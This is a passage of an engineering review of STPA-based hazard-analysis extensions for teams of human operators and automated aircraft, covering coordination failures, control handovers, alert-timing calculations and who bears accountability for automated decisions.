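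Analysts then identify the internal factors behind this behaviour, much as they would for a single controller. The operator's display may not show B, or the operator may be busy with another aircraft. The automation's rule for breaking off may lack a check that the automation has control.

Third, they ask how each of the nine collaborative control dynamics could have contributed. This is the main addition to STPA's fourth step. The table gives one possible cause for each dynamic.

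| Dynamic | How it could contribute |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | The operator believes that automatic avoidance stays active after a takeover; the automation believes that it is still steering |
| Lateral coordination | The operator and the lead pilot have agreed that B will turn instead, and the pilot has not yet sent the order |
| Mutually closing control loops | The operator relies on distance readings from the automation, which stop when the operator takes control |
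| Shared authority | Both may order a break-off, so the operator leaves it to the automation |
| Transfer of authority | The automation had already decided to turn, but the decision did not reach the operator along with the steering |
| Dynamic authority | The automation may take control by itself only during the photography window, and the operator thinks that the window is still open |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Planner B has begun to take orders from planner A, so the operator expects A's automation to move B away |
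| Dynamic membership | The operator's display has removed B as lost |
| Dynamic connectivity | The satellite link fails after the takeover, before the operator can send the turn |

These causes need different remedies. A warning that B is close would help an operator whose display no longer shows B, but not one whose link has failed, or one who already knows about B and expects the pilot to move it.

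Finally, the analysts look for other factors in the feedback, the control paths and the controlled process. Kopeikin and colleagues leave this part of standard STPA largely unchanged. For example, a late report of B's position could explain why the operator saw no reason to turn.

The second and third parts of the search overlap. A mistaken belief about who is steering is both a flaw in one controller's process model and a failure of alignment between two controllers. It matters little where analysts record it, as long as they count it only once. Checking for alignment is still useful, because a better display might correct the operator's process model but not the automation's.

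Sorting causes by dynamic also lets analysts trace a cause to the design decision that introduced the dynamic. They can do this because Kopeikin's wider framework organises a project's documents in levels, from the system's purpose through its design principles to its architecture, and each level gives the reasons for the one below it.

In the harbour example, that decision was to let the automation take control. Reversing it would remove eight of the sixteen combinations, including all four with an overlap in control. But it would also remove two of the four safe ones, and the remaining two both depend on the operator. If the satellite link then failed again, nobody could turn the wingman.

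### The case study and a second application

Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that already had a hazard analysis. The new analysis found causal factors that the earlier one had not. The thesis also uses this case to illustrate how the results can guide a design.

The result shows that the earlier analysis was incomplete and that STPA-Teaming can add to it. It is much weaker evidence that STPA-Teaming is better than another round of ordinary STPA. As with Thomas's tests, any second search might have found something new, and this one could build on the first.

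Kopeikin also had more experience than a typical user, having already co-written two ordinary STPA studies of related systems, Yoo and colleagues' helicopter study and Johnson and colleagues' study of one operator supervising a fleet. The developer of a method also knows what kind of finding it should produce and can hardly avoid looking for it.

The types of factors found would help to distinguish these explanations. More time alone should turn up new factors of every sort, including broken sensors and badly written procedures. If most of the new factors concern handovers, shared authority or similar issues, the prompts probably helped the team find them. Even then, an ordinary STPA team told to pay attention to handovers might have done as well.

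A stronger test would give two groups the same control structure and the same number of hours, and exclude anyone who developed the method from both groups. Reviewers who did not know which group produced each finding could then judge its importance. They would also need to count what the STPA-Teaming group missed, since analyzing combinations leaves less time for single controllers. Such a test would fit Neogi and colleagues' call for relevant, reproducible research as the basis for ensuring that new forms of human-machine teaming are safe.

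Bishop has since applied both ordinary STPA and STPA-Teaming to the airborne laser links mentioned earlier, looking for ways aircraft could lose communication. Bishop found component failures, unsafe decisions inside individual controllers, and flaws in coordination between controllers. For example, two pilots might both turn to restore a blocked line of sight and block it again, although either turn alone would have worked.

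Bishop's study shows that someone other than Kopeikin can use STPA-Teaming, and on a problem other than keeping aircraft apart. But Leveson supervised both theses, so the study is not an independent check of the method. Bishop also expects more traditional hazard analysis to miss causes related to coordination. That is plausible for methods that examine components separately, but the conflicts that Yoo and colleagues found with ordinary STPA suggest that it is harder to improve on.

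## Checking coordination between humans and automated wingmen

On the way home from the harbour, the team has to fly through a corridor between two air-defence zones. The corridor is too narrow for two aircraft to pass each other and stay 150 metres apart, so the lead and wingman A have to go through one after the other. The pilot is flying the lead and the ground operator is steering A. Neither can steer the other's aircraft, so their commands never compete for the same controls, but they can still cause a collision if they time their commands badly.

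Kip Johnson (not the Johnson of the 2021 fleet studies) developed STPA-Coordination for problems like this in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, a 2017 MIT dissertation. Johnson's premise is that when decision-makers depend on one another, safety results partly from how they coordinate. The pilot and the operator depend on each other because the safe moment for either aircraft to enter the corridor depends on where the other one is. They coordinate to manage this dependence, perhaps by agreeing on an order beforehand, following a standing rule or watching each other.

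Coordination is not the same as communication, as a slide in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) points out. The pilot and the operator could coordinate without talking in flight if the mission plan always sent the lead first and A three minutes later. They could also talk throughout the return flight and still send both aircraft into the corridor at the same time, if each thought the other was waiting.

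### From a flawed element to a loss scenario

STPA-Coordination adds steps to STPA in which analysts ask how coordination could lead to unsafe control. Johnson's guidance for these steps consists of four cases of flawed coordination and nine coordination elements, which are things that coordination depends on. These elements are a different list from the nine collaborative control dynamics.

*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) groups its main findings from a Norwegian drone course under five of the coordination elements: authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding.

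Analysts might apply these elements to the corridor example, where the unsafe control action is "The ground operator steers wingman A into the corridor when the lead is inside it and flying more slowly [H-1]." The lead's transmitter stays off until the lead has passed through the corridor. For each element, the analysts ask whether it is missing or flawed and, if so, how that could have led to the unsafe control action.

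| Element | Question for the analysts | Possible loss scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Do both know who decides, and which messages are orders? | Before going silent, the pilot says that the lead will leave first. The pilot means this as an order, but the operator takes it as a proposal and sends A at the time in the original plan |
| Communication | Can each tell the other what the other needs to know? | The pilot decides to make one more pass over the harbour, which delays the lead, and cannot tell the operator |
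| Feedback | Does each find out what the other has actually done? | Nothing shows the operator whether the lead has come out of the corridor, so the operator assumes that it has |
| Predictability | Can each foresee what the other will do? | The lead usually takes two minutes to fly through. The operator does not know that the pilot slows down whenever the radar warning sounds |
| Common understanding | Do both mean the same thing by what they have agreed? | They agree that A will follow "three minutes behind". The pilot counts from the lead's entry into the corridor, the operator from its departure from the harbour |

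In all five scenarios the operator believes the corridor is empty. An analyst who stopped at that belief would record that the operator's process model was wrong and probably recommend a better display of the lead's position, which would be useless while the lead is silent. Examining the reasons for the belief suggests other remedies. The plan could name who decides the order, or define when the three minutes start.

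The elements also interact. The pilot's extra pass would do no harm if the operator could see the lead come out at the far end, because good feedback would make up for the missing message. Stensrud and colleagues found that the hazards in their analysis often involved several elements. Analysts who go through the elements separately should therefore also ask which flaws are dangerous only in combination, and which ones a working element would make up for.

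Analysts can find some of these problems without the extension. Hobbs and colleagues included an unexpected wingman manoeuvre, which is a failure of predictability, in their list of causes because a stakeholder happened to suggest it. With the coordination elements, the analysts would have asked about predictability wherever two controllers depended on each other.

### STPA-Coordination or STPA-Teaming

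Kopeikin and colleagues include lateral coordination among their nine dynamics, so STPA-Teaming covers coordination between peers. But its main addition is the search for unsafe combinations of control actions, which suits controllers that can act on the same vehicle or pass authority to each other. STPA-Coordination is the more natural choice when controllers have separate vehicles or jobs and depend on each other's results.

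Each method tends to miss certain kinds of problem. In the break-off example, one hazardous combination had the operator in control of wingman A while only the automation ordered the turn. Listing the combinations forces the analyst to ask whose order the autopilot would obey. An analyst using the coordination elements could miss this question even after establishing that everyone knew who was steering, that the links worked and that both controllers had detected wingman B.

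Conversely, an operator may receive so many correct messages over a working link that the important one goes unread. None of the nine dynamics in STPA-Teaming concerns the amount of communication. An analyst could still find this overload in the ordinary part of step 4, under feedback that a controller ignores, but STPA-Coordination has a direct prompt for it. STPA-Coordination also has a direct prompt for the "three minutes behind" agreement, though its advantage there is less clear because STPA-Teaming's search for problems of cognitive alignment might reveal the problem too.

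The two methods' workloads also grow differently as a team gets larger. The harbour team's six controllers form 15 pairs, so asking about nine elements for every pair would take 135 questions, far fewer than the thousands of combinations in STPA-Teaming. However, each question about common understanding takes much longer to answer than a combination takes to judge, and analysts who look only at pairs may miss a problem that arises only among three controllers.

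At the concept stage, before the exact control actions are settled, analysts can ask who depends on whom and how they will coordinate. Listing combinations of those actions is more productive later. For the harbour team, analysts might use STPA-Coordination for the pilot and the operator, and STPA-Teaming for everything that can steer wingman A.

### Johnson's two comparisons

Johnson tested STPA-Coordination on the integration of uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations and compared the results with an existing official functional hazard analysis. In a functional hazard analysis, analysts consider what would happen if each function of a system were lost or went wrong. STPA-Coordination yielded hazardous coordination scenarios and recommendations that were not in the official analysis.

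A functional hazard analysis examines functions, not how decision-makers depend on each other, so it is unsurprising that a method designed for coordination found new scenarios. It is harder to say how many of them mattered enough to change a design.

The dissertation also extends CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP), a method for investigating accidents. Johnson applied the extension to a 2003 friendly-fire incident involving a Patriot air-defence missile during the Iraq war. It had advantages over the official investigation reports in identifying influences on the accident and producing recommendations.

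This case is useful because the coordination problem occurred in a real accident and was not invented by the analyst. But an investigator who knows how an event ended also knows which dependences to examine. Someone analysing a future wingman lacks that knowledge, so success with CAST-Coordination gives only limited support to STPA-Coordination.

### An automated wingman in an air-dominance mission

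Johnson later supervised the first of two theses at the Air Force Institute of Technology that applied the method to specific aircraft. The US Department of Defense had made AI wingmen a priority, but Pennington (2024) argued in *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design* that engineers lacked a method for designing the coordination between human and autonomous wingmen as a whole. Pennington used STPA-Coordination to analyse a loyal wingman in an air-dominance mission and identified 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, and 83 design considerations.

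The ratio is about three and a half to one, as one would expect if a single design change can address several causes. The larger number needs the same caution as the fleet study's count of scenarios, and is even less reliable because the elements overlap. If an operator mistakes a suggestion for an order, for example, the analyst could record the mistake under authority, common understanding or both. The 83 considerations are a better guide to the practical yield, although they are still only points for designers to weigh.

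Pennington did the analysis in SysML, a modelling language for describing a system as linked elements instead of in separate documents. An extension called RAAML (Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language) provides elements for safety analysis, including STPA and fault trees. The standards body that maintains RAAML published it in 2023, but the guidance on STPA was only six pages long, with ten images. Pennington proposed changes to the guidance so that analysts could document STPA better and include the coordination extension.

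Each loss scenario remains linked to its unsafe control action, hazard and loss, so if the designers remove a control action, the analysts can follow the links to find everything that depended on it. They can also reuse an element without copying its text. A linked model would make it easier to spot an error like the misdirected fault warning in the Have Leash requirements, but an analyst could still link the wrong requirement to the fuel value.

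In their talk, Pennington and colleagues reported similar benefits from the loyal-wingman model, including traceability, easier revision and a single authoritative version of the analysis. They also listed working in the cloud, which they marked as a perceived benefit.

The modelling took 54 hours. Pennington and colleagues suspected that a learning effect had influenced the time spent on the first two steps, and noted that steps 2 to 4 increasingly demanded creativity and knowledge of the system. The second point suggests that software speeds up the bookkeeping more than the thinking. Dividing 54 hours by 290 scenarios would give a misleading time per scenario, because the total is for building a model, and a team new to SysML or to air combat would work at a different pace.

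Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2025) have since published an article on the method, *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*, in Safety Science. It appeared online in October 2025 and in the January 2026 volume. Its four authors include Kerianne Hobbs, who also led the ordinary STPA study of Have Leash. Stensrud and colleagues cite the article as evidence that STPA-Coordination is useful for modelling complex interactions between human and AI agents, and drew on Pennington's approach for their own analysis.

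In the other thesis, *Model-Based Approach to Support Safety Driven Design and Satisfy MIL-STD-882E Requirements*, Shea (2025) followed a small uncrewed aircraft system through two design reviews. The analysis produced 41 design considerations for the preliminary review and 78 for the later critical design review, probably because the design was more detailed by then and gave analysts more to examine. But a consideration that emerges only at the later review will usually cost more to act on.

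Shea also mapped the products of STPA-Coordination to the process required by MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard. A programme that has to meet the standard is more likely to adopt a method if its results count towards compliance. Shea also surveyed subject-matter experts on using the model itself as the main way to communicate safety information. Johnson supervised this thesis too, so it adds a new application of the method but not an outside assessment of it.

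### A drone course in Norway

Stensrud and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who are outside Johnson's group, applied STPA-Coordination to people operating real aircraft. They did this during their institute's certification course for operators of Valkyrie, a system of small drones. The drones use onboard automation to avoid collisions, land and carry out surveillance. When something goes wrong, a fallback module called HAL can determine what they do next, and a fail-safe module called Captain Sully applies emergency-landing principles.

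The course lasted five days, with a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of live flying. Operators controlled up to three drones through an interface that was the same in the simulator and in flight. They alternated between two roles:

- The mission operator assigned tasks to the drones, monitored them and analysed the scene.
- The vehicle operator handled launch, landing and batteries.

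The researchers collected voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and the instructors' debriefings, and held structured reviews after the exercises. They analysed two sessions in detail, both held on 1 February 2024, before the final examination. Strong gusts interrupted session 2a, but the operators completed session 2b despite poor visibility and low cloud.

In both sessions, the operators followed the syllabus and the operating guidelines, so stricter compliance with the existing rules would probably not have prevented the coordination problems.

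The operators sometimes misjudged whether a message was an order or a remark from a peer, particularly when they switched roles. Tasks then started late, and the operators' expectations diverged. A switch could cause this confusion because the speaker's voice stays the same, so the listener has to interpret the message by the speaker's current role. Suppose the vehicle operator says that drone 2 should land. If the same person had said this a minute earlier as mission operator, it might have meant that the drone should give up its task. Now it could be a warning about the battery, a request or a decision.

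When the drones detected something, the system alerted the operators with messages such as "new detection". These alerts were effective, but during multi-drone operations they sometimes overwhelmed the operators, who missed cues or responded late. The control diagram would still show the feedback link as working in such a case. Stensrud and colleagues recommend that the ground station filter and prioritise messages, but a filter could hold back the detection that the mission operator most needs.

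Operators were also unsure which sensor the drones would prioritize and whether a drone would continue a task. The fallback procedures, however, worked reliably when a drone lost its link or ran low on battery. Predictability therefore depends on the operator's knowledge as much as on the automation, because an operator who does not know the software's rules cannot predict its behavior, even if it always follows them.

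That distinction affects the remedies. Stensrud and colleagues propose clearer displays of task status and of who has command authority in each role, which follow directly from the findings. They also propose reinforcing the fallback modules, HAL and Captain Sully. This may be worthwhile, but it would not show an operator which sensor comes first. In their discussion, they suggest addressing that problem by making the automation's logic more transparent.

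### Mapping the work instead of the people

The Norwegian analysis uses the elements differently from Johnson's. Stensrud and colleagues used all nine to identify unsafe control actions in step 3, before moving on to loss scenarios. In Johnson's account, the added analysis concerns how coordination leads to unsafe control. Using the elements early may reveal more unsafe actions, but it can also lead analysts to write causes such as "role unclear" into the actions themselves. The STPA handbook advises leaving causes until step 4.

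They also added a network map, which they took from research on robots in disaster response. Each point on the map is a work function, such as assigning tasks or managing batteries. A line between two functions means that one needs information from the other, commands it or has to coordinate with it. For example, the message "Drone 2 low battery" goes from the vehicle operator to the mission operator along an information line, and the command "Track vehicle" goes from the mission operator to a drone along a command line.

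A map of functions is useful for a course like this one because it stays valid when the operators swap roles. The analysts need only record who is performing each function at the time. The map can also show bottlenecks. If the detections of three drones, the battery warnings and the instructor's changes to the scenario all go to the mission operator, that person is likely to fall behind first. But the number of lines leading to an operator is a crude measure of workload, since one urgent message can take more attention than ten routine ones.

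### How much the Norwegian study can support

Stensrud and colleagues report coordination breakdowns across all nine elements and argue that the method achieved a completeness that ad hoc methods could not have. They did not compare it with an ad hoc analysis of the same sessions. They used STPA-Coordination because they had already noticed coordination problems during the course. The study therefore shows that analysts can use the method to organise known problems and turn them into proposals, but it is weak evidence that the method would have predicted the problems before anyone flew.

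The paper's data do not fully support its claim that adding STPA-Coordination to simulator-based training improved understanding and team coordination. Establishing this would require a comparison with operators who took the same course without the material from the analysis, or at least scores from before and after the material was introduced. The paper has no control group and does not give the number of participants. Operators also improve over five days of practice, whatever method the course designers used.

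Stensrud and colleagues cite other studies in which people who first trained in a simulator later flew better. Those results support using simulators, but they don't show that scenarios derived from STPA-Coordination are better than the ones an experienced instructor would write.

The sessions also make it hard to separate causes, because they differed in wind, visibility and length. A problem that was worse in one session could have come from the weather, fatigue or the way the operators worked together. Stensrud and colleagues warn that the simulator lacks real time pressure and emotional strain, and does not fully reproduce bad conditions. Coordination that works in the simulator may therefore fail in flight.

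A further gap for mixed teams is that both Valkyrie operators were on the ground and no crewed aircraft took part. A lead pilot who confuses an order with a suggestion has to resolve the confusion while flying, with less time and a more restricted view of the drones than a ground operator, and could be among those killed.

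## Assigning responsibilities and writing design constraints

Suppose the ground operator has taken over wingman A and is steering it towards the lead without noticing. In one loss scenario, the operator's display gives no warning until no turn can keep the two aircraft 150 metres apart. This finding changes nothing until analysts turn it into a safety constraint and give a controller the duty to keep it. The constraint might read:

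- SC-5: While a person steers a wingman, it must turn away early enough to stay 150 metres from every other aircraft.

Like the team's earlier constraints, SC-5 does not specify who should act. In *A Systems-Theoretic Framework for Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures*, Poh (2025) postpones that choice until engineers know more about the design.

Aircraft designers cannot meet every constraint themselves. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), which covers electric aircraft that take off vertically in British airspace, identified 317 unsafe control actions and traced the causes of the 110 with the highest priority. This gave 377 causal factors and 432 requirements, later cut to 124. Of these, 56 were gaps in existing aviation regulations, policies or procedures, so nearly half the shortlist needs a decision from someone other than the designers. One drawback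 of the ranking is that the other 207 unsafe control actions got no causal analysis.

A remedy can introduce a control action that needs its own analysis. Yoo and Gregorian (2021) consider a rotorcraft whose wounded or ill operator slumps onto the controls and moves them. They recommend that the aircraft monitor the pilot's health, posture and attention and engage its automation without pilot input. The automation might then take control from a healthy pilot who leans forward to pick up a map during a landing, so the analysts have to repeat step 3 for the new action.

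### A test for every assignment

When analysts propose a controller for a constraint, they can check three conditions:

- **Authority:** The controller has the permission and the technical means to issue an action that keeps the constraint, and no other order overrides it.
- **Feedback:** The controller finds out that it has to act, and then whether the action worked.
- **Time:** The controller can notice, decide and act, and the vehicle can respond, before the hazard occurs.

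The assignment fails if any of the three is missing. The harbour team has an example of each failure.

| Missing | Assignment | What happens in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Separation monitor A keeps A away from B while the operator steers | The monitor detects B in good time and orders a turn, but the operator's steering bypasses it and A flies on |
| Feedback | Separation monitor A keeps A away from the lead while the lead is silent | The monitor could turn A at once, but it has no position for the lead and lets an unsafe route through |
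| Time | The ground operator keeps A away from the lead over a slow satellite link | The operator sees the danger and orders the right turn, which reaches A too late |

All three cases can end in the same collision, but the flight records would differ. They would contain an order that had no effect in the first case, no order in the second, and a correct but late order in the third. An investigator who looked only at the late order might conclude that the operator was slow, even though nobody could have given the order in time.

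The remedies are not interchangeable either. A faster link does not reconnect a monitor that the design has disconnected from the autopilot, and reconnecting the monitor does not solve the problem of a silent lead.

Neogi and colleagues set a similar standard for safety assessments that rely on a pilot to deal with a fault. The pilot must be aware of the situation and have the time and skill to respond. The test above has no separate condition for skill. Analysts can partly cover it under time, by measuring the reactions of operators who have had as little recent practice as the real ones will have. But an unpractised operator may also give the wrong order promptly, so a controller that passes the test on all three of its conditions may still act badly.

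Neogi and colleagues also point out that if the software controlling the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft has a catastrophic fault, it is unclear what the pilot could do, however skilled. An analyst who lists "pilot recovers the aircraft" as the response to that fault has named a controller without checking that the pilot has any means of control.

### How early the alert has to come

The time condition needs numbers, and the ones below are illustrative. Wingman A is closing on the lead at 30 metres per second. The ground operator takes 3 seconds to notice an alert and order a turn. The link adds 1 second in total, for the alert on its way to the operator and the order on its way back. A then needs 4 seconds to manoeuvre. The aircraft must never be less than 150 metres apart, so:

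alert distance = minimum separation + closing speed × (noticing time + link delay + manoeuvre time)

= 150 + 30 × (3 + 1 + 4) = 390 metres

The wingman must therefore send the alert by the time the aircraft are 390 metres apart.

If the link delay grows to 5 seconds, the whole sequence takes 12 seconds and the required alert distance rises to 510 metres. If the designers leave the alert at 390 metres, the aircraft will be only 30 metres apart when A finishes its manoeuvre, even though the operator reacts as quickly as before and the alert comes at its specified distance.

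Designers cannot always move the alert out to 510 metres. Suppose A normally flies 450 metres from the lead. If it starts to close at 30 metres per second, it reaches the minimum in 10 seconds. The operator and the manoeuvre use 7 of them, which leaves at most 3 seconds for the link. With a 5-second delay, the operator fails the test at this spacing, and the designers have to change something else. They could move the aircraft further apart or limit the closing speed to 25 metres per second.

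Designers could also assign SC-5 to the separation monitor and keep it active when the operator takes over. If the monitor needs half a second to react, it has to detect the danger by the time separation falls to 285 metres and start the turn by 270 metres, regardless of the delay on the satellite link. The monitor would still need the lead's position, so this assignment would meet the timing requirement but not the feedback requirement whenever the lead stopped reporting its position.

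The formula is conservative in one way, because it uses A's full closing speed throughout the manoeuvre. If the closing speed fell steadily to zero over the 4 seconds, A would cover 60 metres instead of 120.

The 3 seconds for noticing may be too short. If this is a typical time, the operator will often take longer. If both wingmen send alerts at once, the operator may spend 3 seconds on B before turning to A, and A's alert distance becomes 480 metres. Analysts should therefore use the time a slow operator would need on a busy day.

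The 390-metre figure also depends on an assumption about the link that may stop being true after the aircraft enter service. Poh's dissertation includes a method for identifying the assumptions behind design decisions and deriving requirements that keep them valid during development and operation. Here the team might be required to measure the link delay throughout the flight and warn the operator when it exceeds 1 second. The designers would also have to decide who takes over SC-5 at that point.

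### Deriving the responsibilities first

Designers have often divided work between people and machines by listing what each does better. Neogi and colleagues object that such lists assume that human abilities stay the same whatever the design, and consider the person and the machine separately. A designer who gives the machine every task it is good at may leave the person without the awareness needed to do the remaining tasks or to intervene.

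In the talk *A Safety-Driven Framework for Developing System Architectures*, Poh (2025) has engineers work out what the system must do before they decide who does it. The main example is air traffic management for urban air taxis. In one scenario, traffic management receives a report of a possible collision but does not deal with it because it is busy with other conflicts. Poh derives two requirements from this scenario. Traffic management must coordinate aircraft to resolve any conflict it identifies, and it must admit only as many aircraft as it can manage. A designer who thought only about helping a busy controller work faster could easily miss the second requirement.

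The engineers then build up the control loops:

1. They separate requirements that describe a decision, such as resolving conflicts, from those that restrict how to make it or how the aircraft should respond. One restriction is that traffic management must make sure an aircraft has received its instructions.
2. They combine each decision with its restrictions into one control responsibility.
3. They work out the knowledge, control actions and feedback that each responsibility needs, as the harbour analysts did. To know that an instruction has arrived, for instance, traffic management needs an acknowledgement from the aircraft.
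4. They connect the responsibilities. Feedback comes from wherever the information already exists, and a control action goes to whatever has to take it into account. If two responsibilities rely on the same information and no control action connects them through it, they need a sideways link to keep their versions consistent.

Unlike the harbour team's responsibilities, these are not yet assigned to any person or machine. Poh calls the result a conceptual architecture, a diagram that shows only the responsibilities and the information that passes between them.

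Next, the engineers draw up different ways to assign the duties and apply STPA to each. They merge the resulting scenarios into one list and mark the options under which each scenario can occur. If a scenario can occur under only one option, they record that difference as a criterion for choosing between the options. They still have to prevent the scenarios that can occur under every option, even though these don't help them choose.

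### Dividing the work in a rotorcraft

In *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an Stpa-Based Approach*, Poh, Leveson and Copeland (2025) used STPA to derive the control responsibilities needed to fly an advanced rotorcraft safely. They then compared ways to divide these responsibilities between the pilot and the automation, considering both safety and human factors, to help designers select a preferred division. An earlier master's thesis (Poh, 2022) developed a conceptual architecture for a pilot and an automated flight controller on medical evacuation flights in poor visibility.

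In a hypothetical helicopter landing in a dust cloud, responsibility for keeping the aircraft clear of obstacles during the descent could be assigned in two ways. The pilot could steer while the automation gives warnings, or the automation could steer with the pilot able to take over.

| Scenario | Pilot steers | Automation steers | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot loses sight of the ground and drifts into a tree | Yes | No | Dependence on the pilot's view |
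| The automation mistakes thick dust for an obstacle and keeps breaking off the landing | No | Yes | Ability to land despite false detections |
| The automation drifts towards a tree, and the pilot takes over too late | No | Yes | Time to correct a wrong decision |
| Neither the pilot nor the sensors detect a thin wire | Yes | Yes | None |

Two criteria favour the pilot and one favours the automation, but the single criterion may outweigh the other two if pilots lose sight of the ground in most dust landings and the sensors rarely mistake dust for an obstacle. The table has no probabilities, so the designers have to get them elsewhere or rely on judgement.

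They may also think of a better division. The automation could hold the helicopter's position over the ground while the pilot decides when to descend. This division would need a new analysis, because sharing a task creates conflicts that neither original option had.

Poh's air traffic study likewise compared a central system that resolves all conflicts with one in which the aircraft resolve their own, and then developed an arrangement in which the central system and the aircraft share the task. To illustrate the danger of sharing, Poh used the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, where an air traffic controller told one crew to descend while their aircraft's collision avoidance system issued an instruction to climb.

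Poh also checked the comparison of central and decentralised control against two earlier studies. The STPA-based comparison yielded 19 benefits and drawbacks, compared with 9 in the earlier studies. The largest difference was in feedback and other inputs, where five came from the STPA-based comparison and none from the earlier studies. For the path from the controller to the aircraft, both had three.

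A method built on control loops can be expected to produce more points about control, and Poh did the counting. A longer list makes designers less likely to overlook a drawback, but it does not show that they would choose a safer system. Poh's case for the method depends partly on when designers can use it. In a 2024 paper in the STAMP Workshop's list of publications, Poh, Leveson and Neogi argue that the simulation models now used to compare air traffic concepts are difficult to apply early in development.

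### Tracing a finding to a design decision

In Poh's architecture, an engineer can trace any element back to the requirement and the scenario that led to it. Kopeikin (2024) makes the findings of STPA-Teaming traceable in much the same way, using the levels of project documents mentioned earlier.

For the harbour team, such a trace might run as follows:

1. Hazard: An aircraft of the team is less than 150 metres from another aircraft [H-1].
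2. Unsafe combination: The operator has control of wingman A, but only the separation monitor orders it to break off.
3. Cause: The operator believes that automatic avoidance stays active after a takeover.
4. Architectural decision: The operator's steering commands bypass the separation monitor.
5. Reason for the decision: The operator must be able to steer a wingman whose software has failed.

The last entry gives the reason for the bypass. An engineer who saw only the first four might remove the bypass, and nobody could then steer a wingman whose monitor kept commanding turns away from an aircraft that was not there. An engineer who knows the reason can look for another way to let the operator override a faulty monitor. For instance, a takeover could replace only the planner, and the operator could have a separate command to switch off the monitor. That command would need its own entries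 in the table of unsafe control actions.

Engineers can also use these records to trace a design change to its consequences. If the air force replaces the satellite link with a slower one, they can trace the change to SC-5 and find that the alert distance depends on the delay. This is especially useful when a flight test forces a late fix. But they can't trace the change if nobody recorded that the 390 metres assumed a 1-second delay. Kopeikin illustrated the approach on the crewed-uncrewed team already used to test STPA-Teaming, so the example does not show how well other engineers would keep such records over years of design changes.

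### Keeping a constraint and answering for it

In the harbour team, a program has the control responsibility for keeping each wingman away from other aircraft (R-6). If the program fails and somebody dies, a board of inquiry can read its logs but cannot hold the program accountable.

In *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork*, Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2014) wrote that automation in nuclear power plants can have the authority to act, but humans always keep the responsibility. They also noted that automation is not "concerned" about the consequences of its actions. Amy Pritchett, whose group ran the drone-delivery simulation described earlier, made the same distinction in a 2026 talk. She said that a person can delegate authority to automation and revoke it, but cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome, as reported in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy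 Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026).

Joe and colleagues and Pritchett both reserve accountability, in the sense used here, for humans. A machine can still have control responsibility, and probably should when no person could act in time. The apparent conflict with the harbour table, which gives responsibilities to programs, is therefore mostly a difference in wording.

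The argument about accountability is that anyone who answers for an outcome must be able to bear its consequences, such as blame, punishment or paying compensation. A program has no money, career or liberty to lose, and penalising it would neither compensate a victim nor give it a reason to behave differently, so someone else must answer for the outcome.

Courts hold companies liable even though a company has no feelings about consequences. Liability can still change what a company does, because the company has money and the people who run it do not want to lose it. An operator of automated aircraft could buy insurance for them, but the operator or the insurer would pay, not the software.

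The claim that a machine cannot be held responsible for what it does is consistent with different rules about which person or organisation should be. US aviation rules make the pilot in command responsible for the flight, even if the pilot is remote and regardless of the level of automation. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) reports that, for self-driving cars, the Law Commissions of England and Scotland recommended making the organisations that supply and maintain an automated driving system liable when the vehicle is autonomous, and the driver liable in all other cases.

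### Blame without control

If the law holds the nearest human accountable and the design leaves that person little to do except watch, they may be blamed for events they could not have prevented. Pritchett described supervisors who have to detect subtle problems in complex automation and take over at once, often with an incomplete view and in situations they rarely practise. In the test's terms, these supervisors have the authority to intervene but may lack the feedback and time.

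Pritchett holds that human operators are "poor monitors" and cites a 1951 National Research Council report. Neogi and colleagues read the same report more narrowly, as a finding that people are poor *passive* monitors. Designers should stop relying on people to monitor if they do it badly whatever the task, but can give them a more active part if the problem is passive watching.

Pritchett's own proposals fit the narrower reading quite well. Automation should report what it is doing and why, and request help when it detects that it is reaching its limits. Pilots should fly enough to maintain their skills, and machines could take over dull work such as routine radio calls.

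A request for help would give a supervisor some of the feedback they lack, but only about problems that the automation can detect. An autopilot with a wrong value for the aircraft's weight, like the one on the YFQ-42A, may not detect the error and so may not request help. The request must also come early enough for the operator to act on it. In the earlier calculation, if a wingman requested help at 300 metres, the operator would formally be in charge but unable to recover the situation.

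Removing the human altogether would end the unfair blame, but it would also remove a good deal of protection. Pritchett said that technical malfunctions occur in roughly 20% of normal commercial flights and that pilots usually deal with them quietly. Neogi and colleagues cite a review of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in more than 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or set procedure for the malfunction. Software limited to procedures its designers had foreseen would have had none to follow for these malfunctions.

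*Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* proposes giving each human or machine in a team an "authorised power", the only actions it may take without referring to its superior. These fixed limits allow even a learning program whose behaviour is hard to predict to have a place in the team. The paper also requires every decision to be traceable to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system.

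The harbour team does not fit this scheme as it stands, because each member of the proposed hierarchy reports to exactly one superior, but planner A takes tasks from the pilot and airspace limits from the operator. Referring a decision upwards also takes time. If wingman A had to ask before every avoiding turn, the operator would need the full 390 metres. The designers would therefore have to include such turns in the separation monitor's authorised power. A person could still answer for having set the limits of that power, even if nobody could have approved the particular turn.

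Researchers have used the same kind of hierarchy to identify legal responsibilities for the control of uncrewed weapon systems, and the paper argues that similar principles of liability cover lethal autonomous weapons. Suppose the harbour wingmen carried missiles but were not authorised to fire them. The software would have to refer every release to a person. If that person had 2 seconds and only the software's description of the target, they would have the authority to approve the release but too little time and feedback to assess it, so their approval would be little more than a formality.

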